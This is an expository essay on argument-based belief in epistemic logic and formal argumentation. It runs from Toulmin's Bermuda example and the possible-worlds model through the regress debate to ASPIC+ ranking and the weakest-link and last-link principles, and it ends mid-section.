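# Argument-Based Belief: How Defeasible Arguments Can Ground What an Agent Believes

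## Beliefs and the arguments behind them

An argument-based belief is one that an agent holds because of an argument, whose steps may be reasonable without being certain. Examples include a doctor's diagnosis and a historian's date for an unsigned letter. When the steps are uncertain, later information can undo the belief even if every premise remains true. Logicians try to define exactly when such an argument is good enough to believe on. They draw on epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, and on formal argumentation, which studies the structure of arguments and the conflicts between them. The definition most relevant here, from Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's (2020) *Basic Beliefs and Argument-Based Beliefs in Awareness Epistemic Logic with Structured Arguments*, roughly reserves the term for belief in the conclusion of an argument that survives the evaluation of all the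 arguments the agent considers.

### Harry and Bermuda

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin considers how a speaker who asserts that Harry is a British subject can defend the assertion. If a listener asks "What have you got to go on?", the speaker can answer that Harry was born in Bermuda. The listener may accept this fact and still ask "How do you get there?", and more facts about Harry will not answer that. The speaker now needs a general statement that licenses the step from the fact to the claim, such as "a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject". Toulmin calls this statement a warrant, and in this case statutes on nationality support it. He notes that some warrants entitle the speaker to say "necessarily" and others only "presumably" or "probably". The Bermuda warrant entitles the speaker to claim only that Harry is presumably a British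 subject, because it has exceptions. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, gives Toulmin's two: Harry's parents could be aliens, or Harry could have become a naturalized American.

Suppose we then learn that both of Harry's parents were aliens. We still accept that he was born in Bermuda and that people born there are generally British subjects, but these premises no longer give us reason to conclude that he is British. This doesn't show that he isn't, since he may be British on some other ground.

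In a simpler example of Toulmin's, Harry's hair is red, so it is not black. Given that nothing red is also black, this step is strict, or deductively valid, which means that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. The step from birth in Bermuda to British nationality is defeasible, which means that it gives a good reason for its conclusion but can fail when the reasoner learns more. Classical logic uses only strict steps, so it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Since the 1980s researchers have built nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion.

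A defender of classical logic could object that the Bermuda argument is merely unfinished, and that writing the exceptions into the warrant would make the step strict. The warrant would then be that everyone born in Bermuda is a British subject unless both parents were aliens or the person has since naturalized elsewhere. Such a rewriting is always possible in principle, but it moves the uncertainty from the step into the premises, which is little help to someone deciding what to believe. The speaker would need to establish that Harry's parents were not both aliens, that he has not naturalized elsewhere, and that no other exception in the statutes applies, including those the speaker has never heard of. Hardly anyone who calls Harry British has checked all this. Toulmin's answer, in a passage that Verheij quotes, is that the two sorts of fact have different roles. The birth in Bermuda "by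 itself establishes a presumption of British nationality", while the fact that the parents were not aliens only removes one ground for setting the presumption aside.

Toulmin extended the point to classical syllogisms. Every sister of Jack's has red hair, and Anne is a sister of Jack's, so Anne must have red hair. The syllogism is valid. But if the general premise rests on somebody having once checked each sister, Anne may since have dyed her hair or gone white. If the premise means that every sister has red hair now, the step is strict but the premise is open to doubt. If it means that any sister of Jack's may be taken to have red hair, the premise is secure enough but the step is defeasible. Whether a step is strict therefore depends on exactly how the reasoner states it.

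Longer arguments mix strict and defeasible steps. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel (2021), in *An Awareness Epistemic Framework for Belief, Argumentation and Their Dynamics*, give the example of an animal that is a bird and so has wings, since all birds do, and so presumably flies. The step to wings is strict and the step to flight is defeasible. An argument is a tree with premises at the leaves, one conclusion at the root, and strict or defeasible steps between them. Its subarguments are the parts that are themselves arguments, including the whole; the argument that the animal has wings is one of them. An argument is defeasible if it has at least one defeasible step, and strict otherwise. Prakken (2024) also uses this definition in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*.

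In the 2021 framework of Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel, the premises and conclusion of a defeasible rule must be jointly consistent, and the conclusion must not follow deductively from the premises, since the step would then be strict. The rule's force comes entirely from its content rather than its form. For example, "Peter's bike is in the parking area, so he should be in his office" is a decent inference for somebody who knows Peter's habits, but the same sentence with different nouns may have no force.

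### The possible-worlds model of belief

Epistemic logic had a precise model of belief long before anybody connected it with arguments. The model is based on an idea the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka worked out in 1962, that to have a belief is to rule out some ways the world might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains the idea with the example of Zoe, who wonders whether there is a hen in the yard and whether there is a dog. There are four possible worlds: hen and dog, hen only, dog only, and neither. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she can hear it. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. When she hears clucking, she rules out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so she believes there is a hen. Only one of them contains a dog, so she has no view about the dog.

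The encyclopedia uses the example for knowledge, but the rule for belief is the same. An agent believes a proposition exactly when it is true in every world the agent leaves open. For belief, though, the real world need not be one of the open worlds, so if the clucking comes from a recording, Zoe falsely believes there is a hen.

The simplest version has one agent and one fixed, non-empty set of open worlds. The resulting logic is KD45, named after four principles that all follow from this set-up.

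- K: an agent that believes "if A then B", and believes A, also believes B. If both hold throughout the open worlds, so does B.
- D: an agent that believes A does not also believe not-A. At least one world is open, and no world makes both true.
- 4: an agent that believes A believes that it believes A.
- 5: an agent that does not believe A believes that it does not believe A.

Principles 4 and 5 hold because the set of open worlds is the same from every world. The agent is therefore never mistaken about its own beliefs, though it can be mistaken about other things.

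This model is simple and useful, but it leaves two large gaps. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel observe that models of belief usually cover what an agent believes, and sometimes how firmly, but that most don't capture why. Suppose two people believe that Harry is British. One has seen his birth certificate and knows the law, while the other was told by a fortune-teller. If they leave the same worlds open, the model represents their beliefs identically. Yet the news about Harry's parents should change the first person's mind, and it has no bearing on the second person's reason.

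Because the model leaves out reasons, it has trouble when someone who believes that Harry is British learns that his parents were aliens. The natural way to model learning is to eliminate worlds. The believer starts with only worlds in which Harry is British. Eliminating those where his parents were not aliens leaves either a smaller set in which he is still British or no worlds at all, which violates principle D. Elimination can therefore never produce the retraction that the example calls for. Logicians solve this by ranking worlds by plausibility and letting belief depend on the most plausible ones. The worlds with alien parents then remain available, and in most of them Harry may not be British, so the belief can be retracted. But the ranking is a brute fact in this model. Toulmin's warrant would explain why a British Harry is more plausible than a foreign one, given the birth in Bermuda,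 but the model does not include it.

The other gap is logical omniscience. If an agent believes every sentence in some set, and a further sentence follows logically from the set, the agent believes that sentence too, however long the proof. This holds for the same reason as K, since every open world makes the whole set true and so makes its consequences true. Anyone who believes the rules of sudoku and the clues of a puzzle with exactly one solution would believe the complete solution without working it out. The agent also believes every logical truth, including those too long for anyone to read.

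Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, examines two of Hintikka's replies to this difficulty and one by the logician Max Cresswell. Jago argues that both of Hintikka's replies fail, and that Cresswell's, once amended, reduces to a model that treats the agent's attitude as a relation to sentences, which defenders of possible worlds had wanted to avoid. A more modest response is to keep the possible-worlds model but take it to describe implicit belief, which is whatever follows from an agent's information, whether or not the agent notices it. The sudoku solution is implicit in the clues, but what the solver actually believes needs a separate account.

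Arguments are one candidate for filling both gaps. An agent that believes a conclusion because of an argument has a reason that a logician can write down and examine. If the agent believes only the conclusions of arguments it has considered, its beliefs extend no further than its reasoning. The solver, for example, believes that there is a 7 in the corner only after finding the chain of eliminations that puts it there. There are other ways to supply the missing reasons. Justification logic adds terms for reasons to the language of belief, and evidence logics start from bodies of evidence that may conflict.

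### Having an argument and believing because of it

A passport clerk may know that Harry was born in Bermuda and know the statute, yet think he is British because of his accent. Epistemologists say that she has propositional justification, a good reason available to her, but lacks doxastic justification, which requires believing for that reason. The difference affects how she revises her belief. If she learns that Harry's parents were aliens, she will still think he is British, even though the argument from his birthplace now fails. She will stop thinking so if she learns that he got the accent from a drama teacher, which doesn't affect that argument.

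Leaving aside basic beliefs, which come from observation and similar sources, the formal accounts capture part of this distinction. In the framework of Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel, each agent has an awareness set, which contains the arguments it has considered, whether it built them itself or somebody presented them. If the clerk has never put the birthplace and the statute together, the argument is not in her set, even if she knows both premises. Awareness is weaker than acceptance, since an agent can be aware of silly arguments and of a defeasible argument whose rule it does not accept.

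No condition requires the argument to cause the belief, though. Once the clerk has assembled the argument, believes its premises, accepts its rule and sees no good objection, she qualifies for an argument-based belief, however much the accent influences her. "Because" in these logics concerns what an agent's arguments would support, so a psychologist who wanted to know what moves the clerk would need something more. The omission seems harmless if the question is what she is entitled to believe.

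### Three layers of argument strength

Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel adopt the principle that a rational agent should believe what good arguments support. To explain what "good" means here, they turn to *Argument Strength in Formal Argumentation* (2018), in which Mathieu Beirlaen, Jesse Heyninck, Pere Pardo and Christian Straßer divide the strength of an argument into three layers.

The support layer concerns how strong a reason an argument, taken alone, gives for its conclusion. For example, people born in Bermuda are generally British, so Harry's birth there is a good but not conclusive reason to think he is British.

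The dialectic layer determines which arguments attack and defeat which others. An attack is any conflict between two arguments, and a defeat is an attack that succeeds once their strengths are compared. For example, the argument that Harry's parents were aliens attacks the Bermuda argument's step from birthplace to nationality, and defeats the Bermuda argument if it is strong enough.

The evaluative layer determines which arguments to accept once all the defeats are known. If an archivist shows that the papers describing the parents as aliens are forgeries, the argument from the parents is defeated and the agent can accept the Bermuda argument again.

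At the Bochum workshop, Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim drew similar distinctions. They gave each argument an intrinsic strength, which may come from the certainty of its reason or the reliability of its source. Attacks then weaken the argument, and one can tell whether its conclusion is reliable only by evaluating its overall strength.

Each layer depends on the one before it, since an attack becomes a defeat only after a comparison of strengths, and acceptance depends on the whole pattern of defeats. But an argument that does well in one layer can fail in the next. The Bermuda argument has excellent support and can still be defeated. More awkwardly, an argument with poor support can be accepted. Suppose an agent accepts the rule that people who drink tea are presumably British, and sees Harry drinking tea. This is feeble support for concluding that Harry is British, but if the agent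 thinks of no counterargument, the argument is accepted. To reject it, the agent must either give up the rule or think of an objection, for instance that most of the world's tea drinkers are not British. An agent with bad rules and little imagination can therefore form many argument-based beliefs that it should not have.

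## The regress between believing and judging arguments

If a rational agent believes what good arguments support, it must be able to tell which arguments are good. That judgment depends partly on whether it believes their premises, so believing and judging arguments seem to depend on each other. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel describe this as a tension between two principles that each seem unproblematic alone. Their two papers number the principles in opposite orders, so it is clearer to refer to them by name.

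- The belief principle: an agent should first evaluate its arguments about a question, and then believe what the accepted ones support.
- The premise principle: an agent should treat arguments whose premises it believes as stronger than arguments whose premises it does not believe.

### The dialogue

Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel imagine questioning an agent that holds both principles without restriction. Suppose we ask why it believes that Harry is British. Following the belief principle, it answers that it has an accepted argument from his birth in Bermuda. We ask why it accepts that argument, and it answers, following the premise principle, that it believes the premise. We then ask why it believes that Harry was born in Bermuda. The belief principle applies again, so the agent cites another accepted argument, perhaps from an entry in a parish register. It accepts this argument because it believes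 that the register contains the entry, and it needs yet another argument for that belief. It never reaches a belief that it can hold without first holding a different one.

The dialogue relies on stronger principles than the two above. The premise principle only compares arguments, so an agent could accept an argument whose premise it neither believes nor disbelieves, because nothing defeats it. The logic in the 2020 paper allows this, and an agent that gave this answer would end the questioning. But the problem remains under the weaker principles, because the agent still has to rank its arguments. To do that, it must know which premises it believes, so it must already have evaluated the arguments for those premises.

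An agent that must keep defending its beliefs with finitely many arguments will eventually reach a belief for which it has no argument or reuse an argument, unless it keeps constructing new ones. Epistemologists have defended all three outcomes. Foundationalists think that chains of reasons properly come to an end. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, at least some coherentists choose finite chains that repeat, and infinitists choose infinite chains that do not.

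### Stopping at basic beliefs

Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel side with the foundationalists. They distinguish basic beliefs, which do not come from inference, from inferred beliefs, and apply the premise principle only to the basic ones. An argument then gains strength when its premises are basic beliefs. Basic beliefs help determine which arguments the agent accepts, and the accepted arguments determine what else it believes. If the agent has seen the entry in the register, its belief in the entry is basic and the regress stops there.

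Their example of a basic belief comes from ordinary observation. You walk into your classroom, see three students, and believe there are three students in the room. You could construct an argument for this if someone questioned it, but you do not need one to believe it, because "mere observation is a good enough reason".

The restriction affects longer chains of reasoning. Suppose the agent infers from the register that Harry was born in Bermuda, and from his birthplace that he is British. The belief about his birthplace is not basic, so it adds no strength to an argument that starts from it. The agent must use the whole argument, starting from the register. This is not a problem as long as the agent remembers how it reached each conclusion, but people often forget. In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, Sperber (1997) gives the example of a traveller who learns from a railway employee that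 the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45. Months later the traveller may remember the time but not the employee. Under the restriction, the traveller must either lose the belief or hold it as basic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* introduces the argument for basic beliefs with an example. Someone predicts that Fred will die shortly because he has an untreatable cancer, and then admits that the cancer is only a hunch. The hunch does not justify the prediction, because an inference justifies its conclusion only if the reasoner is already justified in believing the premise. If all justification came from inference, the reasoner would have to complete an infinite chain of inferences or argue in a circle. A finite reasoner cannot complete an infinite chain, and arguing in a circle seems worthless. So if anybody is justified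 in believing anything, some beliefs must be basic, meaning that they are justified without inference.

A sceptic can accept all of this and conclude that nobody is justified in believing anything. The argument also works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the case against circles and infinite chains. The philosopher James Pryor prefers to argue from examples. People who believe they have a headache do not seem to base that belief on any other. This suggests that basic beliefs exist, but not that all other beliefs rest on them.

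The logic keeps the structure of this defence but not all of its content. For Howard-Snyder and Coffman, in *Three Arguments Against Foundationalism*, basic beliefs are justified by definition. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel do not require this, so their basic beliefs can include biases and prejudices as well as sound observations. Their solution therefore explains how the regress can end, but not whether the agent is justified in ending it there.

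### Intuitive and reflective beliefs

Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel also compare their distinction with Sperber's distinction in psychology between intuitive and reflective beliefs. Intuitive beliefs sit in a mental "data-base", and the mind uses them freely as premises without considering where they came from. People hold reflective beliefs because of something else they believe, such as an argument or the reliability of a source. For instance, a pupil who thought "Sun" was the name of a single object hears from her science teacher that there are millions of suns in the universe. She only half understands the claim, but she believes it because she trusts the teacher.

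Sperber has his own regress argument for the data-base. Suppose that believing that P were just having the thought "I believe that P". Mary could have this thought while doubting it or daydreaming, so she would also have to believe the thought, and adding another "I believe that" only repeats the problem. At some point her mind must simply treat a representation as fact. Because this argument is about what holding a belief consists in, it gives some reason to think that minds have starting points but doesn't show that those starting points are reasonable.

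The two distinctions do not quite match. When you hear the doorbell, you believe at once that someone is at the door. Sperber counts this belief as intuitive, although it comes from a spontaneous inference, which is defeasible because a short circuit could have rung the bell. For Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel, the belief cannot be basic, because basic beliefs do not come from inference. But if you have never considered the argument from the bell to the visitor, the belief is not argument-based either, so their division leaves out a very common sort of belief.

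A belief can also change from intuitive to reflective. In *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* (2010), Sperber debates the point with the anthropologist Maurice Bloch. Bloch puts compost on his cabbages without thinking about why, and looks for reasons only when the cabbages grow badly. Sperber agrees that people can take a reflective attitude to any intuitive belief they consciously hold. The classroom belief would become reflective in the same way if a colleague asked how you knew.

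*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that reasoning serves mainly to produce and evaluate arguments in communication. On this view, people judge by intuition whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so every argument ultimately rests on intuitive judgments. This bears on a second regress, which concerns the steps of an argument. Suppose someone predicts Fred's early death from a short line on his palm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a controversial principle on which this person also needs justification for thinking that palm lines are related to length of life. If that justification had to come from a further inference, with a step of its own, the regresses would multiply. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel avoid this by giving the agent a set of accepted defeasible rules, for which it needs no argument. Mercier and Sperber's account makes this a plausible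 description of how people reason. It is less reassuring as a standard for how they should reason, because a palm reader's inference may also rest on intuition.

### Is the regress harmful?

Infinitists think that an endless series of further questions does not threaten belief. In *Infinitism*, Klein argues that a foundationalist's stopping points are arbitrary. He asks what makes a supposedly basic belief a proper place to stop. If the answer is that it comes from observation, he asks whether that makes it more likely to be true. If the foundationalist says yes, they have given a further reason, and the chain continues. If they say no, or don't know, their entitlement to the belief is in doubt. Klein's example is the "Wednesday Foundationalist", who treats any belief formed on a Wednesday as basic. Nobody holds this view, because there is no reason to think that beliefs formed on Wednesday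 are more likely to be true than those formed on Friday.

Foundationalists usually reply that Klein confuses two levels. You can be justified in believing that there are three students without being justified in believing that this belief is justified. Klein accepts this distinction for propositions, but thinks it doesn't help a person who has understood the question and cannot answer it. Turri, in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, offers a better reply: a foundationalist can meet such challenges just as well as an infinitist, and can even allow infinite chains of justification. In the classroom you can cite your good eyesight if somebody asks, but the observation was enough to justify your belief before anybody did. This reply does not help with prejudices, though, because a person with a basic prejudice may have nothing to cite, and the logic gives that belief the same standing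 as an observation.

Klein's positive view also has difficulties. He agrees that no finite mind can complete an infinite chain, but thinks a believer needs to give only "enough" reasons, a number that depends partly on context. He does not work out what counts as enough. He also has to explain how any belief on the chain gains warrant, the standing that knowledge requires, if each gets it only from the next. He answers that giving a reason creates new warrant, even when the reason has none yet. This implies that the prediction about Fred gains a little warrant from a mere hunch about cancer, though not enough for knowledge. The foundationalist's account is more convincing on this point. Klein also grants that a belief must have a proper causal history to count as knowledge, which brings him closer to his opponents.

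The regress is harmful for a logic of belief in any case, because a definition of belief has to settle which sentences the agent believes. If an agent believes whatever its accepted arguments support, and accepts only arguments whose premises it believes, an endless chain of arguments doesn't settle this. An infinitist logic would need a rule for premises that the agent has not yet defended. The obvious rule is to take them for granted until someone questions them, but then they would work much like basic beliefs that are open to later challenge.

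### Fixing belief and acceptance together

A coherentist could treat neither belief nor acceptance as coming first. Leaving counterarguments aside, the agent would look for a set of beliefs and a set of accepted arguments that fit each other. It would accept exactly the arguments whose premises it believes, and believe exactly the conclusions of the arguments it accepts.

The problem is that more than one pairing of beliefs with accepted arguments may fit. Suppose an agent has just two arguments. One is that Harry has a British passport, so he is presumably British. The other is that he is British, so he presumably has a British passport. If the agent believes neither claim, it accepts neither argument, and its beliefs fit the arguments it accepts. If it believes both claims, it accepts both arguments, and they fit again. But in the second case it has no evidence about Harry, and with two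 similar arguments about Portugal it could as easily conclude that he is Portuguese.

This problem arises in autoepistemic logic, which formalizes reasoning about one's own beliefs. In an example from *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023), a mother and father can jointly allow their child candy when each one's permission rests only on the other's. This may be harmless for candy, but it is unacceptable in a computer system that controls access to files, where it would give someone access only because it assumed they should have it. *Founded World Views with Autoepistemic Equilibrium Logic* (2019) gives the smallest case, in which a statement can be derived only from the belief in that statement, and reports that all authors find it counterintuitive for the agent to end up with the belief.

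*Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* (2011) is more tolerant of self-supporting beliefs and points out that people do hold them. Self-confidence can improve a performance that then supports the confidence, and the placebo effect is similar. But in these cases the belief helps to make itself true, whereas believing that Harry is British does not make him British.

The natural way to rule out self-support is to choose the smallest pair of sets that fit. The agent starts with no beliefs, accepts whatever arguments it can, adds their conclusions to its beliefs, and repeats. But every argument in the logic of Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel has at least one premise, so an agent that starts with no beliefs never acquires any. It needs basic beliefs to start from, which leads back to foundationalism.

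Many coherentists would say that this misrepresents them. *Lecture 17* (2025), a set of notes for an epistemology course, separates linear coherentists, who allow chains of justification to loop, from holistic coherentists, who deny that justification passes along a chain at all and hold that a belief gains it from belonging to a coherent whole. Klein, following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, answers that holism makes every belief basic, with coherence as the property that makes it basic, and that one can still ask whether coherent beliefs tend to be true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) adds that coherent beliefs may have no connection with sensory experience. For example, someone looking at an empty classroom could have a perfectly coherent set of beliefs that includes there being three students in it.

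These replies work against the view that coherence is enough, but not against the more modest view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls weak foundationalism. On that view, coherence cannot justify beliefs from scratch but can strengthen beliefs that already have some warrant. If three unreliable witnesses independently give the same date for a letter, their agreement is better evidence than any one report. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's foundationalism leaves out this coherentist insight, since in their logic a defeasible argument from all three reports ranks no higher than a defeasible argument from one.

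### Can an argument overturn an observation?

Suppose a colleague tells you that one of the three people in your classroom is a parent visiting the school. You would probably stop believing that there are three students, but an agent in Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's logic could not. In the 2020 version, an argument defeats a basic belief only if it is at least as strong, so it would have to be a strict argument from other basic beliefs. The agent's basic beliefs would then contradict each other, which the model rules out. In the 2021 version, a basic belief counts as a strict argument with a single line, and no argument can defeat a strict one. The 2021 paper also allows an announcement only if it is true and compatible with what the agent already believes, so the agent could lose the classroom belief by forgetting it but not by learning that it was wrong.

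A foundationalist can reply that you observed only that you seem to see three students, and that the step from there to there being three students is defeasible. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel treat perception this way in an example from the philosopher John Pollock, where an agent infers that an object is red from seeing it as red, and a red light would undermine the inference. This reply accounts for the colleague's news, but it gives up the classroom example, because the belief about the students is no longer basic. If you never considered an argument from how the room looked, then by their definition you didn't believe that there were three students, which is hard to accept.

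A better repair is to let arguments overturn basic beliefs. Foundationalism requires only that some beliefs do not get their justification from other beliefs, and it can allow other beliefs to take that justification away. The doorbell belief could then count as basic too, and you could drop it on hearing about the short circuit. But the restriction stopped the regress by making the strength of arguments depend on basic beliefs, and not the reverse. If arguments can also remove basic beliefs, then removing one changes the strength of every argument that starts from it, possibly including the argument that removed it. The logic would need a rule for the order of these changes, and as defined it has none.

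## How strongly an argument supports its conclusion

An argument can be weak because of its premises or because of how it gets from them to its conclusion. To compare arguments in these respects, logicians need an exact definition of an argument's parts. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel adapt theirs from ASPIC+. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* describes ASPIC+ as a framework for specifying a logic, rather than a logic itself. The user chooses a language, strict rules, defeasible rules, premises and a ranking of arguments. For example, one user might enter statutes and another medical generalisations.

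### The parts of an argument

The knowledge base, or stock of premises, consists of axioms, which are certain and so can't be attacked, and ordinary premises, which can be. In *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken define an argument as anything you can build by applying the following clauses finitely many times.

- Any sentence in the knowledge base is an argument, with itself as its only premise and as its conclusion.
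- If a strict rule leads from some sentences to a new one, and there is already an argument for each of those sentences, then joining these arguments with the rule makes an argument for the new sentence.
- The same holds for a defeasible rule.

The definition is recursive and defines longer arguments in terms of shorter ones, so one can work out an argument's properties from those of its parts. For example, the premises of a long argument are all the premises of the arguments it joins.

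Suppose the knowledge base contains the sentences that a parish register records Harry's birth in Bermuda and that the entry is in the usual clerk's handwriting. A defeasible rule leads from these to the conclusion that Harry was born in Bermuda, and a second defeasible rule leads from that to the conclusion that he is a British subject. A strict rule then gives the conclusion that he is either a British or a Portuguese subject. A sample argument in Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's 2020 paper has the same structure.

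This argument has two premises and five subarguments: each premise alone, the argument up to the birthplace, the argument up to British nationality, and the whole argument. It is defeasible because it uses two defeasible rules, even though its last rule is strict. Its last defeasible rule goes from birthplace to nationality.

A strict argument can still start from a doubtful premise, as the syllogism about Jack's sisters did. Modgil and Prakken call an argument firm if all its premises are axioms, and plausible if at least one is an ordinary premise. In one of their examples, someone believes that John was in Holland Park, which is in London, and concludes that he was in London. This argument is strict but only plausible, since its premise is open to challenge. For example, a witness may report meeting John in Amsterdam at about the same time.

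They also distinguish strict from defeasible support. Approaches that use only classical logic often forbid an argument to contain spare premises, since a conclusion that follows from two premises gains no support from a third. The same ban would be a mistake for defeasible steps, because extra information can strengthen them. The rule that observations in ideal circumstances are usually correct is stronger than the rule that observations are usually correct, although applying it takes more information. Similarly, the register entry alone would be some reason to think that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the clerk's handwriting makes that reason stronger.

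### Ranking arguments by premises and steps

In ASPIC+, an argument can start only from sentences in the knowledge base. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel let an argument start from any sentence at all, including one that the agent rejects, so they need to sort arguments by the agent's attitude to the premises. Only basic beliefs count here, because counting inferred ones would restart the regress. The 2020 paper distinguishes three classes:

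- arguments whose premises the agent believes without exception;
- arguments with no premise that the agent disbelieves, but at least one on which it is undecided;
- arguments with at least one premise that the agent disbelieves.

An argument is thus only as strong as its weakest premise, so adding a premise can never strengthen a defeasible argument unless it makes the argument strict. The premise about the handwriting ought to strengthen the argument about Harry, but adding it leaves the argument in the same class at best, and moves it to a lower class if the agent has not looked at the handwriting.

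The middle class is also rather mixed. Suppose an agent has no idea whether Harry's parents were aliens. An argument with both "they were aliens" and "they were not aliens" as premises belongs to the middle class, because the agent is undecided on each, although the premises cannot both be true. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel mention that one could separate such arguments from those whose premises might all be true together, but leave the distinction out for simplicity.

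Another difficulty is that "believes" in these definitions means implicit belief. In the sudoku example, an argument that starts from the 7 in the corner would therefore have a believed premise before the solver had found the 7. In the 2021 paper, Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel avoid this by assuming that an agent that is aware of an argument can determine its own attitude to the premises without inference, for instance by observation. This is reasonable for a register entry that the agent can look up, but not for the 7, which the solver has to infer.

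For the steps of an argument, the 2020 paper adopts a single principle: other things being equal, a strict argument is stronger than a defeasible one. Combining this with the three classes of premises gives six ranks, from strongest to weakest:

1. believed premises, strict
2. believed premises, defeasible
3. some undecided premise but none disbelieved, strict
4. some undecided premise but none disbelieved, defeasible
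5. some disbelieved premise, strict
6. some disbelieved premise, defeasible

Premises take priority, and the steps only break ties. Any two arguments are comparable, since each has exactly one rank.

As an example of the ranking, suppose an agent has read the parish register, does not know which town Harry comes from, and has heard him speak without a foreign accent. The agent considers four arguments.

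- The register records Harry's birth and his sister's, so it records at least two births. This is strict with believed premises, so it has rank 1.
- The register records Harry's birth in Bermuda, so he was presumably born there, so he is presumably British. This has rank 2.
- Harry was born in Hamilton, and Hamilton is in Bermuda, so he was born in Bermuda. The step is strict but the agent is undecided about Hamilton, so this has rank 3.
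- Harry has a Portuguese accent, so he is presumably Portuguese. This has rank 6.

It makes sense that the argument from Hamilton ranks below the argument from the register. A valid step passes on whatever support the premise has, and here the agent has no reason to accept the premise. But an agent can also be undecided about a sentence it thinks very probably true, because basic belief requires truth in every world the agent leaves open. If the agent were almost sure about Hamilton, the argument would still have rank 3, below even the weak argument from Harry's tea-drinking.

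The tea argument also ties with the argument from the register, because both have believed premises and at least one defeasible step. The ranking doesn't depend on how good the defeasible rules are or how many of them an argument uses, so a chain of twenty doubtful steps ranks as high as a single reliable step.

The 2021 version is simpler still. The agent disregards every argument that has a premise it does not believe, and among the rest it ranks strict arguments above defeasible ones. The agent can therefore no longer accept an argument with a premise it does not believe, as it could in the 2020 version. Disregarding these arguments does not affect those with believed premises, because an argument with a doubtful premise is always weaker in the 2020 ranking and so could never defeat them.

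The simpler 2021 version no longer distinguishes open questions from settled ones. If one agent has no view on whether Harry's parents were aliens and another believes that they were not, the argument from alien parents has rank 4 for the first agent and rank 6 for the second. In the 2021 version both agents disregard the argument, even though only the undecided agent has a reason to look up the parents' nationality before relying on the register. Neither version distinguishes good defeasible rules from bad ones.

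### Last link and weakest link

ASPIC+ lets its user rank the defeasible rules. A rule might have high priority because it is reliable, because it is recent, or because a higher court set it. The user must then turn this ranking of rules into a ranking of arguments. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) lists the weakest-link and last-link principles as two of the most popular ways to do so. In the simplest case, where an argument is a single chain, the weakest-link principle gives it the priority of its lowest-ranked defeasible rule, and the last-link principle that of its last defeasible rule.

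Modgil and Prakken compare the principles with an example about a professor who snores in a university library. Someone who snores presumably misbehaves (priority 1, the lowest). Someone who misbehaves may presumably be denied access to the library (priority 3, the highest). A professor presumably may not be denied access (priority 2).

| Principle | Snores, so misbehaves, so access denied | Professor, so access not denied | Outcome |
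|---|---|---|---|
| Last link | 3 | 2 | access denied |
| Weakest link | 1 | 2 | access not denied |

In Modgil and Prakken's full definition, weakest link also compares the premises. If both arguments have uncertain premises and defeasible rules, one is weaker only if both its premises and its rules are weaker. Modgil and Prakken stipulate that the premise that the professor snores is less certain than the premise that the person is a professor, because otherwise neither argument would be weaker than the other. Last link ignores the premises unless neither argument contains a defeasible rule.

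If an argument draws two defeasible conclusions and then combines them in a strict step, it has two last defeasible rules, so comparing it with another argument means comparing sets of rules. Earlier work used an "elitist" comparison, on which a set is weaker than another if one of its rules ranks below every rule in the other set. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) adds a "democratic" comparison, on which a set is weaker if each of its rules ranks below some rule in the other set.

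The choice between the elitist and democratic comparisons matters even in the library example. The argument for denying access uses rules of priority 1 and 3, and the argument against uses a rule of priority 2. On the elitist comparison, the argument for denying access is weaker, because 1 is below 2. On the democratic comparison, the argument against is weaker, because 2 is below 3. If both premises are certain, weakest link with the democratic comparison therefore denies the professor access. The name "weakest link" hardly suggests this result, since the weakest rule, of priority 1, makes no difference. Pardo, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation* that the debate over the two principles centres on the elitist comparison.

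Modgil and Prakken compare the library example with another of exactly the same form. Someone born in Scotland is presumably Scottish (priority 1), a Scot presumably likes whisky (priority 3), and someone who loves fitness presumably does not (priority 2). Under last link, a fitness lover born in Scotland likes whisky, and under weakest link they do not. Weakest link seems to do better here, because the uncertainty about whether the person is Scottish should carry over to any conclusion about whisky.

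In the library example, some people prefer last link because they think the conflict that matters is between the two rules about access. The rule about snoring only settles whether the professor has misbehaved, and once that is settled, the rule's uncertainty seems irrelevant. Examples like these have led to the claim that last link suits reasoning about norms and weakest link suits reasoning about what is true.

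### Norms and beliefs

The verdicts may differ because the priorities measure different things. *Weakest Link in Formal Argumentation*, the earlier conference paper by Chen, Pardo and colleagues, distinguishes two readings. On the prescriptive reading, priorities give the order in which to apply the rules. The reasoner repeatedly applies the strongest rule whose conditions hold, skipping any rule that would contradict an earlier conclusion. In the whisky example, only the rules about fitness (priority 2) and birthplace (priority 1) are applicable at the start. The reasoner first concludes from the fitness rule that the person does not like whisky, and then from the birthplace rule that the person is Scottish. The rule about Scots and whisky is now applicable, but the reasoner skips it because it would contradict the first conclusion. This result agrees with weakest link.

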